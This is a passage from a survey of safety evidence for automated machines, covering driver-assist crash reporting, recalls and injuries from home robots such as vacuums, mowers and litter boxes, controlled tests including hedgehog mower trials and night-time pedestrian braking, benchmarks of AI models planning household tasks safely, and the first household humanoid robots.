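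The Standing General Order can't resolve the dispute, because it doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a basis for comparing companies. The senators want the agency to collect mileage, road types and operating conditions. NHTSA asks for some of this in its investigations. Its July letter to Tesla required monthly mileage for FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving since July 2024. If Tesla complied, NHTSA may be able to calculate crash rates that the public can't.

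### Redacted reports of fatal crashes

According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes as confidential business information. Journalists spent much of the second half of 2026 trying to work out what had happened from the unredacted parts of the reports.

The most puzzling cases involved cars that had stopped. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model 3 that was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with driver assist engaged, when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. A nearly identical death had occurred in Florida weeks earlier. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons in both cases. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill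 and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths in the federal filings.

A car might stop in a live lane for several reasons. The software might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would belong under perception. It might have stopped deliberately because the driver had not responded to warnings. That would belong under state, because the false assumption would be that stopping is safe wherever the car is. A part might have malfunctioned, or the driver might have pressed the brake. NHTSA had closed its inquiry into unneeded braking only that June, partly because the cars in those complaints had not come to a complete stop, so it matters whether the software stopped these two.

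The narrative and the software version would probably narrow the possibilities. Under the order, NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether a claim of confidentiality is justified. The senators asked the agency why it lets Tesla withhold so much.

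## Scattered case reports: robot vacuums, mowers and other home machines

In the United States, no order like the one for driver-assist crashes covers robot vacuums, pool cleaners or mowers. The public evidence on these machines consists of recall notices, a fire service's warning, a few news stories and owners' online videos. Hardly any of it comes from an engineer who examined the machine. Most of the injuries were minor, and the exceptions help show what usually keeps injuries from being worse.

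### Recalls of cleaning robots

No cleaning robot appears to have been recalled in the United States, Britain or Japan because of how it moved. The recalls that exist concern overheating.

Aiper's Elite Pro, a pool-cleaning robot, can short-circuit if its owner plugs in the charging cord without the adapter. This is close to foreseeable misuse, since the cord evidently fits. CPSC lists one minor fingertip burn. Aiper offered owners its Seagull Pro robot as a replacement. It later had to recall that model too because the adapter could overheat, according to CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025). The table also lists the pool robots in CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) and the Eufy robot vacuums in a notice from Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency (2024).

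| Recalled product | Units | Reports | Injuries | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiper Elite Pro | 22,000 | 17 | 1 minor burn | Charging without the adapter |
| Aiper Seagull Pro | 32,660 | 19 | None | Adapter overheats |
| Wybot S1 and Osprey 700 Max | 5,000 | 10 | None | Battery overheats |
| Eufy vacuums and spare batteries (Japan) | 11,725 | 9 fires | None listed | Faulty battery |

The Eufy case looks like a plain malfunction. Anker, the maker, traced the fault to a batch of batteries from one week in December 2022 and estimated that 0.07% of the packs might overheat. At that rate, about eight of the 11,725 units in Japan would overheat, which is close to the nine fires in the notice, although investigators had not determined the cause of every fire.

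In 2022 Husqvarna recalled about 1,400 robotic mowers in the United States because the battery could overheat, according to CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard (Recall Alert)* (2022). *Husqvarna Robotic Lawnmower*, the British recall notice from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, attributes the problem to the charging pattern "stressing" the batteries. The charger may therefore have worked as designed, with no bad part involved. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covers about 2,700 docking stations with a circuit board that can short-circuit when damp. Mower docking stations normally stand outdoors, so the designers should have expected damp.

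Batteries dominate these recalls partly because they hold nearly all of a small robot's energy. Suppose a robot vacuum weighs 4 kilograms and travels at 0.3 metres a second:

energy of movement = ½ × 4 × 0.3² = 0.18 joules

A robot vacuum can do very little damage by bumping into somebody's ankle. The Tokyo revolving door had at least 500 times as much kinetic energy, by the lower of the two earlier estimates. But the vacuum's battery might store 37 watt-hours, or about 133,000 joules, and can burn down a room if it fails.

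Reporting rules also skew the record towards fires. Japanese companies must tell the government about serious accidents with their products, so a minor injury such as a bruised ankle would not appear in the government's notices. The notice that includes the Eufy recall lists 11 new accidents across all products, nine fires and two serious injuries. One of the fires involved another Eufy vacuum, which melted while charging. The weekly reports from NITE, Japan's product-safety institute, have the same bias. NITE (2025) lists a self-propelled vacuum that apparently caught fire while charging in Gifu that June. The cause was still under investigation.

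### A sleeping woman's hair

The best-known injury from a robot vacuum's normal movement happened in South Korea, where the machine sucked up the hair of a 52-year-old woman napping on the floor and kept running for more than a minute. She called the emergency number, and firefighters freed her. She lost a few strands of hair, according to Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*.

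The facts are uncertain. Crowe took the story from another website and called the robot a Roomba, but iRobot, which makes the Roomba, later said the machine wasn't one of its models. Nobody seems to have published an inspection of the robot. Journalists chose the story because it was funny, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The case does show that a robot vacuum could plausibly injure someone without any part being broken. Its brushes are meant to pull in hair, and it has no obvious way to tell loose hair from hair attached to a head. Sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, but the designers seem to have assumed that people's heads would be well above the floor during cleaning. That is an assumption about behaviour, because anyone with long hair who lay down in the same place would have been at risk. The case stays unclassified under the coding rule because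 the model is unknown, so nobody can check its manual or test procedure for evidence that the design depended on that assumption.

Owners also complain of tripping over robots and of robots that spread a pet's mess across the floor. There seem to be no official figures for either. A robot that may be anywhere in a room is safe only if people look down before they step, which is an assumption about behaviour. Someone with poor eyesight may not see it even then, so the assumption is also about population. With the pet's mess, the false assumption is about perception, namely that anything on the floor is either an obstacle the robot will detect or dirt it can clean up.

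### Robots that moved electric heaters

The Tokyo Fire Department (2019) investigated two home fires involving robot vacuums. In December 2018, a robot was cleaning an upstairs living room where an electric heater stood 50 centimetres from a sofa. The resident was downstairs when the fire alarm went off, and came back to find the heater touching the sofa and the furniture on fire. Two months later, a robot was set to run on a timer in another home while the resident was out. A heater under a desk moved and started a fire that burned 20 square metres. An office worker nearby noticed the smoke. Nobody was hurt in either fire.

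The department then ran tests with a robot from the same maker on a wooden floor like the one at the scene. The robot pushed the heater and in some collisions turned it, so that objects beside or behind the heater could catch fire. The robot also caught the heater's cord in its mechanism and dragged the heater by it. The tests showed that a working robot can do what the department suspected, which makes the evidence much stronger than a news story.

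Robot vacuums normally turn back when they touch a wall, but they can push a light heater across a smooth floor, presumably because it slides before it presses back hard enough for the robot to register an obstacle. The design was safe only if anything the robot could push was safe to push. This failure belongs under population, which covers the objects near a device as well as the people. Perception may also have failed, but the department did not report what the robots' sensors registered.

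The robot's low energy gave no protection here because the heat came from the heater, which the robot only had to move half a metre. An 800-watt heater gives off 800 joules every second, more than 4,000 times the robot's kinetic energy.

Heaters were already known to be dangerous near furniture and bedding. NITE (2020) counted 1,361 fires involving heating appliances in the ten years to March 2020. The most common cause was contact with something flammable, with 187 cases, and 97 of them involved electric heaters. NITE advised people to keep flammable objects away from heaters, and to switch off and unplug them before leaving the room. It does not appear to have warned that robot vacuums could move heaters. The usual advice is meant for heaters that stay where their owners put them, and in a home with a robot they may not.

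The fire department told owners to unplug electric heaters before letting a robot run automatically. This is sensible but easy to forget with a timer, because the owner sets the timer once and the robot then starts by itself on days when the heater may be on.

### Mowers and the people on the lawn

A robotic mower travels slowly too, but its blades don't. Suppose a 10-kilogram mower moves at half a metre a second and has a fixed bar blade that weighs 200 grams, measures 30 centimetres and spins at 3,000 turns a minute. The moving mower has 1.25 joules of energy. The energy of the blade is

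½ × (mass × length² / 12) × (turning speed in radians per second)² = ½ × 0.0015 × 314² ≈ 74 joules

or about 60 times as much, in a part designed to cut. Some makers reduce this danger with small pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, as *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, a study of mowers and hedgehogs, explains.

Unlike the cleaning robots, a robot mower has been recalled over how it behaved. CPSC (2008) announced the recall of about 530 LawnBott mowers because the blades kept turning when somebody lifted the machine and a gap at the side could let a foot get past the shield. The importer knew of one person who had lifted a mower and received minor cuts. CPSC didn't mention a faulty part, and the recall covered four models sold over two years, so the design was probably at fault. Its safety depended on the assumption that nobody would pick up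 a running mower or put a foot beside it.

Blade guards and lift sensors protect a standing adult fairly well. The mower's outer shell hits the adult's shoe before the blades can reach it, and the lift sensor stops the blades if the adult picks up the machine. But the guard has to leave a gap at the bottom for the grass, and if a toddler is sitting on the lawn with a hand flat on the ground, the hand could pass through the gap without stopping the mower. The lift sensor would react only once the mower started to climb over the hand or arm, when the blades might already be very close.

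An adult sunbathing with a hand on the grass could be hurt in the same way, so this too is mainly a false assumption about behaviour. Population also matters, because small hands and feet reach further under a guard and toddlers spend more time on the ground.

A sensor can also wear out through normal use. Honda's Miimo mowers have an obstacle sensor whose mounting shaft can stick after repeated bumps, so that the mower no longer detects what it hits. OPSS's *Honda Miimo Robotic Lawn Mower* calls this a "manufacturing defect" and rates the risk as serious. That label is doubtful, because the recalled serial numbers for most of the models start within the first 50 and run into the thousands, which suggests a weakness in the design rather than a bad batch. The sensor also fails from the very bumps it is meant to detect. If Honda relied on owners to notice a stuck sensor, the case belongs under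 upkeep, but the notice doesn't show whether it did, so the case remains undetermined.

### Injured children and conventional mowers

There appears to be no medical report in English, German, Swedish or Danish of a child hurt by a robotic lawn mower. Doctors have published a good deal about children and lawn mowers, but the published series mostly describe much heavier machines. Koskimäki (2026) studied ten injured children in Finland, eight of whom were hurt by ride-on mowers. Their median age was four. Seven had crushed limbs, six had open fractures, and seven needed an amputation. The incidence was 1.1 cases a year per 100,000 children at risk.

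Robotic mowers are lighter and slower than ride-on mowers and often have smaller blades, so these figures should not be applied to them. The figures are still evidence about who is on the lawn. None of the children hurt by the ride-on mowers was operating the machine, and nine of the ten accidents happened in home gardens in summer. No adult other than the driver witnessed any of the accidents. A robotic mower has no driver, so in the same garden there might be no adult watching at all.

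Makers deal with this partly through warnings. In May 2018, after receiving reports of injuries, near misses and technical faults, the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) sent inspectors to shops around Stockholm. *Marknadskontroll av robotgräsklippare i butik* (Arbetsmiljöverket, 2018) describes how they opened the boxes of 19 models and checked the labels, the declaration of conformity and the manual. All 19 models included the required warning never to let children be near the mower or play with it while it is running.

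The inspectors did not test how the mowers performed, so the result shows only that the makers had printed the right warnings. Those warnings are also hard to follow, because people buy a robotic mower so that they don't have to be there while it works, but somebody has to be there to keep a child away. The Swedish retailer Biltema took the same approach in its *Clarification concerning Robot lawnmower LMR24, 17-380* (2018), which tells owners to keep children and pets out of the mowing area and to switch the machine off before lifting it.

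A better remedy is to make the mower detect a child before it touches one. Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* describes a camera system, launched in 2026, that identifies objects on the lawn and responds according to what they are. This should help when a child is in plain view, but it adds the assumption that the software will recognise a small hand in long grass or a child half hidden by a paddling pool.

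### Why an absence of reports is weak evidence

Sellers sometimes treat a lack of reports as proof of safety. *Robotic Lawn Mower Safety*, from an Australian seller, states that after 20 years and several million sales of robotic mowers, there are no reports of injuries that needed emergency department treatment. It adds that the blades stop immediately when somebody lifts the mower, which was not true of the recalled LawnBotts.

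Like NEISS, a hospital register may not separate robots from other machines. Ulykkes Analyse Gruppen's *Skader som følge af haveulykker i akutmodtagelsen på Odense og Svendborg Sygehus* (2026) counts 4,178 garden accidents treated at two Danish hospitals between January 2021 and July 2026. The register records a tool in 27.4% of them, including 123 accidents with lawn mowers. It has no category for robotic mowers, so the number of robot injuries among the 123 could be zero or several dozen. In one example, a person got a hand into a mower and lost part of a finger, but the description doesn't specify the type of mower.

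The register may also miss young children, the group that matters most here. Only three of the 4,178 patients were under six. The researchers selected cases partly by a code for what the injured person was doing, so they may have excluded a toddler who was playing near a mower rather than gardening.

Safety comparisons also depend on whether injuries are counted per hour of use or per household. If a robotic mower runs for 30 hours a week and a push mower for one, and each type injures the same number of people per household, the robotic mower is 30 times safer per hour but no safer for the family. The rate per household is more useful to a parent. Neither rate appears to be public for robot vacuums, pool robots or mowers.

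Mild injuries and near misses mostly go unrecorded, so a dangerous combination, such as a heater and a robot that often nudges furniture, may go unnoticed until it starts a fire.

### Litter boxes that trapped cats

A self-cleaning litter box uses a motor to sift the litter after the cat leaves. In July 2024 Carli Jay, an American, posted a video about the death of her one-year-old Siamese cat, Mochi. Kinship's *A Woman Says an Automatic Litter Box Killed Her Cat* reports that Mochi's head got stuck when the box, bought on Amazon, began its cleaning cycle during the night. The Daily Dot's *‘There is a reason the Litter Robot is 1K’* quotes Jay's account of finding the cat hanging from the box in the morning.

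No official investigated, but there is evidence for the mechanism besides Jay's account. Philip Bloom, a filmmaker who reviews litter boxes on YouTube, bought a unit of the same kind and tested it with a toy cat. The inner part, which has an opening for the cat, moved upwards while the toy was still in the opening and trapped it against the outer shell.

According to The Refined Feline, a company that sells cat products, the litter box had a safety feature that was supposed to pause the cycle when it detected a cat, but the cycle soon resumed. When the reviewer tested it with his fist, the machine trapped his hand painfully. A software update addressed the sensor problem, but the box arrived without the update and didn't prompt him to install it.

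The false assumptions were that the sensors would detect a cat in the opening (perception), that a short pause would give the cat time to get out (response), and that owners would find and install an update nobody had told them about (upkeep). Population was not the problem, because any designer of a litter box must expect a cat to put its head inside. Bloom's test supports a specification failure, though without the maker's documents it can't rule out a faulty sensor in Jay's box.

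These machines are light and slow, so by the measure used for the robot vacuum they should be safe. But low energy protects against a blow, not against a motor that keeps pulling. Ignoring friction, the force at a moving edge is

force = motor power / speed of the edge

If a motor delivers 5 watts to an edge that moves at 2 centimetres a second, the edge can press with up to 250 newtons. That is two and a half times the limit in the reversal tests for power windows, which also require the squeeze to be brief. Gearing a motor down slows the machine but increases its force, so protection has to come from a force limit, a clutch that slips or a sensor that reverses the movement. Cole and Marmalade's *Which unsafe self cleaning litter boxes have sadly claimed cats lives* (2024), an article on a cat blog, lists pinch, infrared and weight sensors among the basic requirements for these boxes.

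No regulator appears to have recalled these boxes. One possible reason is that product-safety agencies exist to protect people, and hospital surveillance doesn't record injured cats. Another is that the seller is hard to identify. *End the sales of generic front closing self cleaning litter boxes*, a petition, alleges that companies sell the same design under several names to avoid legal action. Whatever the motive, an owner who hears a warning about one brand may not realise that their own box has the same design.

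## Controlled tests: what they measure and what they leave out

The toy cat that Philip Bloom put in a litter box was a *test surrogate*, an object that stands in for a person or animal in a safety test. Unlike someone studying accident reports, a tester can create a rare and dangerous situation, repeat it and change one thing at a time. But a toy cat provides evidence about real cats only if it resembles them in the ways that affect how the machine behaves. If a litter box detects cats by weight, a toy that is too light could make a safe machine look dangerous.

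A safety test therefore depends on environment assumptions of its own. A pass is good evidence that a device won't injure people only if

- the device responds to the surrogate as it would to a person;
- the speed, light and other conditions are at least as difficult as those in ordinary use;
- the measured result, such as a force, is a reliable guide to injury.

The garage-door openers that reversed on a block of wood but not on a child-sized mannequin had passed a test in which the stand-in for a person was too stiff. A poor stand-in can also make a safe device fail, as carmakers found with the sharp-rimmed hemisphere that NHTSA first chose to represent a child's knee.

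### Robotic mowers and dead hedgehogs

Hedgehogs feed on lawns at night, when some owners run their mowers. In 2020, the biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models of robotic mower on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* describes how they sorted the carcasses into four weight classes and placed them in the mower's path in three positions: standing, lying with the back to the mower, and lying with the belly to it. Each mower made 12 runs, 216 in total.

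No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even the models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. None detected the youngest animals, which weighed under 200 grams, even on contact. In 36 of the 54 runs with these animals, the mower passed over them without leaving a visible injury, because they were lower than the blades. In 45 of the 180 runs with older animals, the blades injured the animal. The injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs, disembowelment and one partial decapitation.

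Seven of the 18 models injured no carcasses, while one Honda model injured a carcass in eight of nine runs. Mowers with fixed blades caused injuries in 27 of 50 runs, compared with 18 of 130 for those with pivoting blades. European safety rules already required the blades to stop if something lifted the mower. In some runs the blades stopped within seconds of contact, but in others the safety features didn't react and the blades cut the carcass.

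Tests on carcasses can't show whether a hedgehog would run away or curl up. For *Facing Danger* (2023), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues sent a mower without blades towards 50 live hedgehogs and stopped it half a metre away, or a metre away for the first ten. The hedgehogs responded in seven ways, the most common of which (43%) was to stand with the snout tucked in. However, the researchers had placed every hedgehog in that posture at the start, so the figure may partly reflect the set-up.

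Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, then tested 19 models on carcasses in six positions. In one run, a mower turned away before contact, but it may have detected a camera rather than the carcass, and it didn't turn away when the team repeated the run. The risk of injury was highest for animals about 7 cm tall and fell for taller ones. Blade type no longer made a clear difference, but only two of the 19 models had fixed blades. The earlier analysis had also treated runs with the same mower as independent, which overstates the evidence. Pivoting blades are probably safer, but how much safer is less certain than the first figures suggest.

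The researchers propose a standard test with two sizes of dummy, one 7 cm tall and the other at least 10 cm. Each dummy would stand on a coconut mat, 3 metres from the mower, for 60 runs, 20 facing the mower and 20 turned to each side. A mower would fail if its blades damaged a dummy in any run. To earn a "hedgehog-safe" label, it would also have to avoid driving over one.

Sixty runs still leave some room for luck. If a mower injures a hedgehog with probability *p* in each encounter, its chance of a clean record over *n* runs is

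(1 − p)ⁿ

A mower that injures one hedgehog in 20 would have about a 5% chance of completing 60 runs without an injury. Each injury-free record from 2020 covers roughly ten runs. Over ten runs, even a mower that injures one hedgehog in four would have about a 6% chance of injuring none.

The proposed test has no dummy under 200 grams, although no mower detected animals that small. It also leaves out curled-up hedgehogs, which a rigid dummy can't imitate. The team was still developing the dummy when it published the proposal, and warned that a faulty dummy could lead makers to change their mowers in ways that harm hedgehogs. Frozen and thawed carcasses gave similar results, which suggests that firmness may not matter much, but only 12 of the carcasses were frozen.

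### Braking for people in the dark

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Versions that detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. The benefit comes in daylight, and crash records show no reduction at night.

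In 2022, IIHS added a night-time track test of automatic braking for pedestrians. Only four of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022).

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road, and varied its clothing and the street lighting. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the Subaru stopped in every run except one, in which the mannequin wore reflective strips. When the mannequin wore white, the Mazda slowed less under brighter lighting. Streetsblog USA (2025) reported that both the Mazda and the Honda had trouble detecting people in reflective clothing. IIHS concluded that clothes that make people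 conspicuous to drivers may hide them from automatic emergency braking systems.

The result matters even though the testing was "non-standard", as Honda said, because road workers wear reflective strips at night. A fairer objection is that three cars from one model year can't represent the whole industry.

The low speed matters too. Suppose that a system starts braking at the same distance from a pedestrian whatever the car's speed, and that this distance is just enough to stop from 40 km/h. At a higher speed *v*, the car would hit the pedestrian at

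impact speed = √(v² − 40²)

A car that barely passes the test could kill somebody on a faster road, because its impact speed from 80 km/h would be 69 km/h.

IIHS tests for collisions between vehicles use a passenger-car target, a motorcycle target and a semitrailer. More than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far have earned an acceptable or good rating, up from just over 70% of 2025 models. But a test shows only what happens at the speeds it includes. Ford designed BlueCruise not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more, and no test below that speed could expose this limit.

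### Ratings for driver monitoring

IIHS also rates how well driver-assist systems keep drivers attentive. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated only one of 14 systems, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable. It rated two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS's requirements for a good rating include monitoring both the driver's gaze and hands and giving visible and audible warnings.

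These ratings measure the safeguards, not drivers' attention. Judging by the ratings, weak safeguards were common at other makers too, so Tesla, which NHTSA described as an industry outlier, stood out because it combined them with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

### Pain thresholds as limits for robots

Industrial robots increasingly work beside people without a fence between them. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, limits how hard such a robot may press on or hit each part of a worker's body. A 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification. The limits are based partly on measurements of pain, because researchers have little data on how much force causes a mild injury and can't ethically injure volunteers to find out.

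DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, commissioned the main study from the University of Mainz. The volunteers were 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. An instrument pressed on 29 places on the body to measure the lowest pressure that caused each volunteer pain.

According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, limits from this study apply only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body. The limits for impacts and for pinching by blunt surfaces were preliminary estimates from earlier literature. In later experiments described in DGUV (2019), researchers gradually increased clamping and impact loads until volunteers felt slight pain, which produced a full set of limits.

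For a healthy worker, a pain limit is cautious, since pain usually begins before injury. DGUV classes contact at this level as an unpleasant strain, not an injury. The limits are much less informative about homes. In Japan's census of revolving doors, 21 of the 22 people with serious injuries were under ten or at least 70, outside the age range of the Mainz volunteers.

A toddler's skull is thinner than an adult's, and the neck is weak for the weight it carries. A toddler may also be unable to push a robot's arm away or explain what hurts, whereas a worker who feels pain can usually step back or press a stop button. Scaling down the adult limits for size would not account for these differences, and nobody could ethically repeat the Mainz experiment on toddlers.

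The limits also leave out falls. A steady push tips over a person who doesn't step back when

force = weight × distance from the body's centre line to the edge of the feet / height of the push

A 12-kilogram toddler weighs about 118 newtons. If the distance is 7 cm and the robot pushes at a height of 80 cm, about 10 newtons is enough to tip the toddler over. That is a tenth of the limit in the power-window tests, and the toddler might feel no pain until hitting the floor.

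### Tests of AI models that plan household tasks

A robot can stay within every force limit and still put a metal spoon in a microwave. Several benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, measure whether AI models can avoid such mistakes when they plan household tasks. Their definitions of a hazard differ widely.

In SafeAgentBench, introduced in 2024, the hazard is usually in the instruction itself, so the safe response is to refuse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 450 of the benchmark's 750 tasks in simulated homes were hazardous, and that models rejected only 5 to 10% of the hazardous instructions.

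People seldom ask a robot to start a fire, so hazards within ordinary tasks are probably more relevant. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 such scenarios with 388 risks. In one, a bottle of oil stands on the stove, and the model has to move it before turning on the burner. The simulator checks for safety at the risky step, because a check at the end would miss a danger that had already passed.

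The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 78.8% of tasks but only 42.5% safely when given a general reminder to consider safety. It took 90.5% of the precautions required after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 30.3% of those required beforehand. When the researchers listed the exact safety conditions, the best safe completion rate rose to 67.5%. The models' main weakness was noticing hazards, since they could often deal with the ones they were told about.

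The best recent score comes from *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), which made the task easier by giving models a complete written description of the home instead of images. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of unsafe actions but also labelled 23% of safe ones as unsafe. An owner might respond to that many false alarms by turning down the safety settings, as somebody apparently did with the sensor at Mori Tower. When the model had to plan whole tasks, it completed 35.8% safely without special guidance and 78.2% with safety guidelines, worked examples and a chance to review its plan.

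The researchers conclude that models struggle to apply what they know about safety over a long plan. Simple arithmetic may explain much of the difference. The average scene has 12 hazards, so a model that catches each one with probability *q* avoids all of them with probability *q*¹². GPT-5-mini recognised 97.4% of unsafe actions, which would give

0.974¹² ≈ 73%

Its best plans avoided every hazard in 70% of tasks. The calculation treats the hazards as independent, which they may not be, but it shows why a high recognition rate isn't good enough for long tasks.

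The 78.2% also doesn't mean a robot would hurt somebody in the remaining tasks. Some were safe but unfinished, and the hazards include dirty plates and open cupboards. In 62% of Gemini's unsafe tasks, the problem was something left behind at the end.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that turns NEISS hospital narratives into written scenarios and generated videos. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Three leading models identified the likely type of injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average, but two of them did much worse with video, which is closer to what a robot has to work with. In 56% of the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could have intervened was accurate to within half a second, long enough for an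 arm moving at a metre a second to travel 50 cm.

| Test | What counts as a hazard | What the model works from | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | A dangerous instruction | A simulated home | Rejected about 10% of hazardous instructions |
| IS-Bench | A risk within an ordinary task | Images of a simulated home | Completed 42.5% of tasks safely after a general reminder |
| CAPSafe | An unsafe action, or an unsafe state at the end | A full written description | Completed 78.2% of tasks safely |
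| ASIMOV-2.0, physical limits | An object the robot can't handle safely | Generated images | Broke the limits in 38.6% of cases |

Newer models than these are already available and would probably score higher, but the tests' omissions are harder to fix. ASIMOV-2.0 draws on accidents that happened without a robot, so it is unlikely to include a robot pushing a heater against a sofa. It also excludes cases on which human raters disagreed, which probably removes some of the hardest ones. IS-Bench doesn't simulate people moving around the home, and CAPSafe leaves out both perception and the control of the robot's body. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) points out that small errors in perception or in a robot's path can injure someone.

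Google DeepMind's newer tests cover some of this. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

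Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including anywhere that safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That arguably includes a home with a toddler.

### When tests and field records disagree

A test and an injury count measure different things:

injuries per year = encounters per year × probability of injury in each encounter

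Tests estimate only the probability, while field records count reported injuries. The two agree on pedestrian braking at night, and the safeguard ratings also fit the crash records. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president compared the technology to "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

For mowers, test results and injury reports seem to conflict. In tests, the blades injured a quarter of the hedgehog carcasses that didn't pass beneath them, yet there are hardly any reports of injured children. Children may rarely be near a running mower, mowers may detect a child more easily than a hedgehog, or hospitals may not record what kind of mower was involved. More collision tests could settle only the second possibility. Checking the first requires observing how often children and mowers share a lawn.

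### Choosing a test surrogate

A surrogate should represent the most vulnerable person or animal likely to encounter the device, not the average user. NHTSA did this with its artificial knee, which was narrower than any knee the agency had measured. Hyundai hasn't disclosed whether it did the same in the severity tests for its power seats.

The surrogate also has to match whatever property the device detects or the injury depends on. Softness matters in a garage door test, height in a mower test, and the way clothing reflects light in a test of a car's camera. One dummy may not be enough. The Door Project's dummy was useful for measuring the force on a trapped head, but a test of falls would need one that can lose its balance.

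Researchers should then check the surrogate against something closer to the real case, as the garage-door study did with its mannequin, and include people or conditions for which they expect the device to fail. For a robotic mower, one such case is a toddler's forearm resting on the grass. The arm may be lower than the smaller hedgehog dummy, so the mower could ride over it more easily, but it is attached to a 12-kilogram child and would resist a push much more. Passing the hedgehog test would not show which effect is stronger, so the arm needs its own surrogate.

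## The first incident reports on humanoid and household robots

A general-purpose household robot is a mobile robot with arms, sold or leased to do many chores in ordinary homes. By December 2026, companies had taken thousands of orders for such robots but delivered very few. The early injury reports therefore concern humanoid robots in museums, malls and test rooms, where the robots' tasks and the people nearby are quite different from those in a home.

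### Orders and deliveries

The Californian company 1X makes NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. It is 5 feet 5 inches tall and weighs just under 66 pounds (30 kg), according to Notebookcheck's *1X NEO*. 1X charges $20,000 for it and plans a subscription at $499 a month. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, describes NEO as a soft-bodied robot that moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge.

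1X launched NEO on 28 October 2025 and took orders for 10,000 robots in five days, according to its *NEO Factory* (2026). By April it had begun full production, but it was giving the first robots to its own employees to test at home. It told customers that some would get a NEO in 2026 and others later. In early November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called the robot "upcoming", and 1X does not appear to have announced a delivery to a paying customer since.

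1X's production figures won't show how many of its robots are in homes, because it also sells to businesses. It has agreed to supply up to 10,000 NEOs between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

OODA Loop reports that a 1X employee can operate NEO remotely, at scheduled times, for tasks the robot can't yet handle, and that the company hasn't specified which tasks NEO will do alone at launch. In any later safety record, hours when a trained person steers the robot will be evidence about the person and the robot together, not about the robot's own software.

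Figure, another Californian company, plans to lease its Figure 03 robot to households for about $600 a month, its chief executive Brett Adcock said in an interview quoted in *Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes* (2026). Koetsier, in *This Humanoid Robot Maker Is Doubling Deliveries Every Month*, estimates that Figure shipped roughly 150 robots in 2025, 60 in February 2026, 120 in March and perhaps 240 in April. These totals cover all customers, not just households.

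Figure has also tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The 44% failure rate is not an accident rate, since a failed trial may only mean a badly folded towel. But it suggests that people will often have to step in and help, which brings their hands close to a moving robot.

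Tesla is further behind with its Optimus robot. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk now expects to deliver it to outside customers around the end of 2027, starting with industrial work. humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* points out that Tesla has never published a count of the robots it has built, although claims of 50,000 circulate widely.

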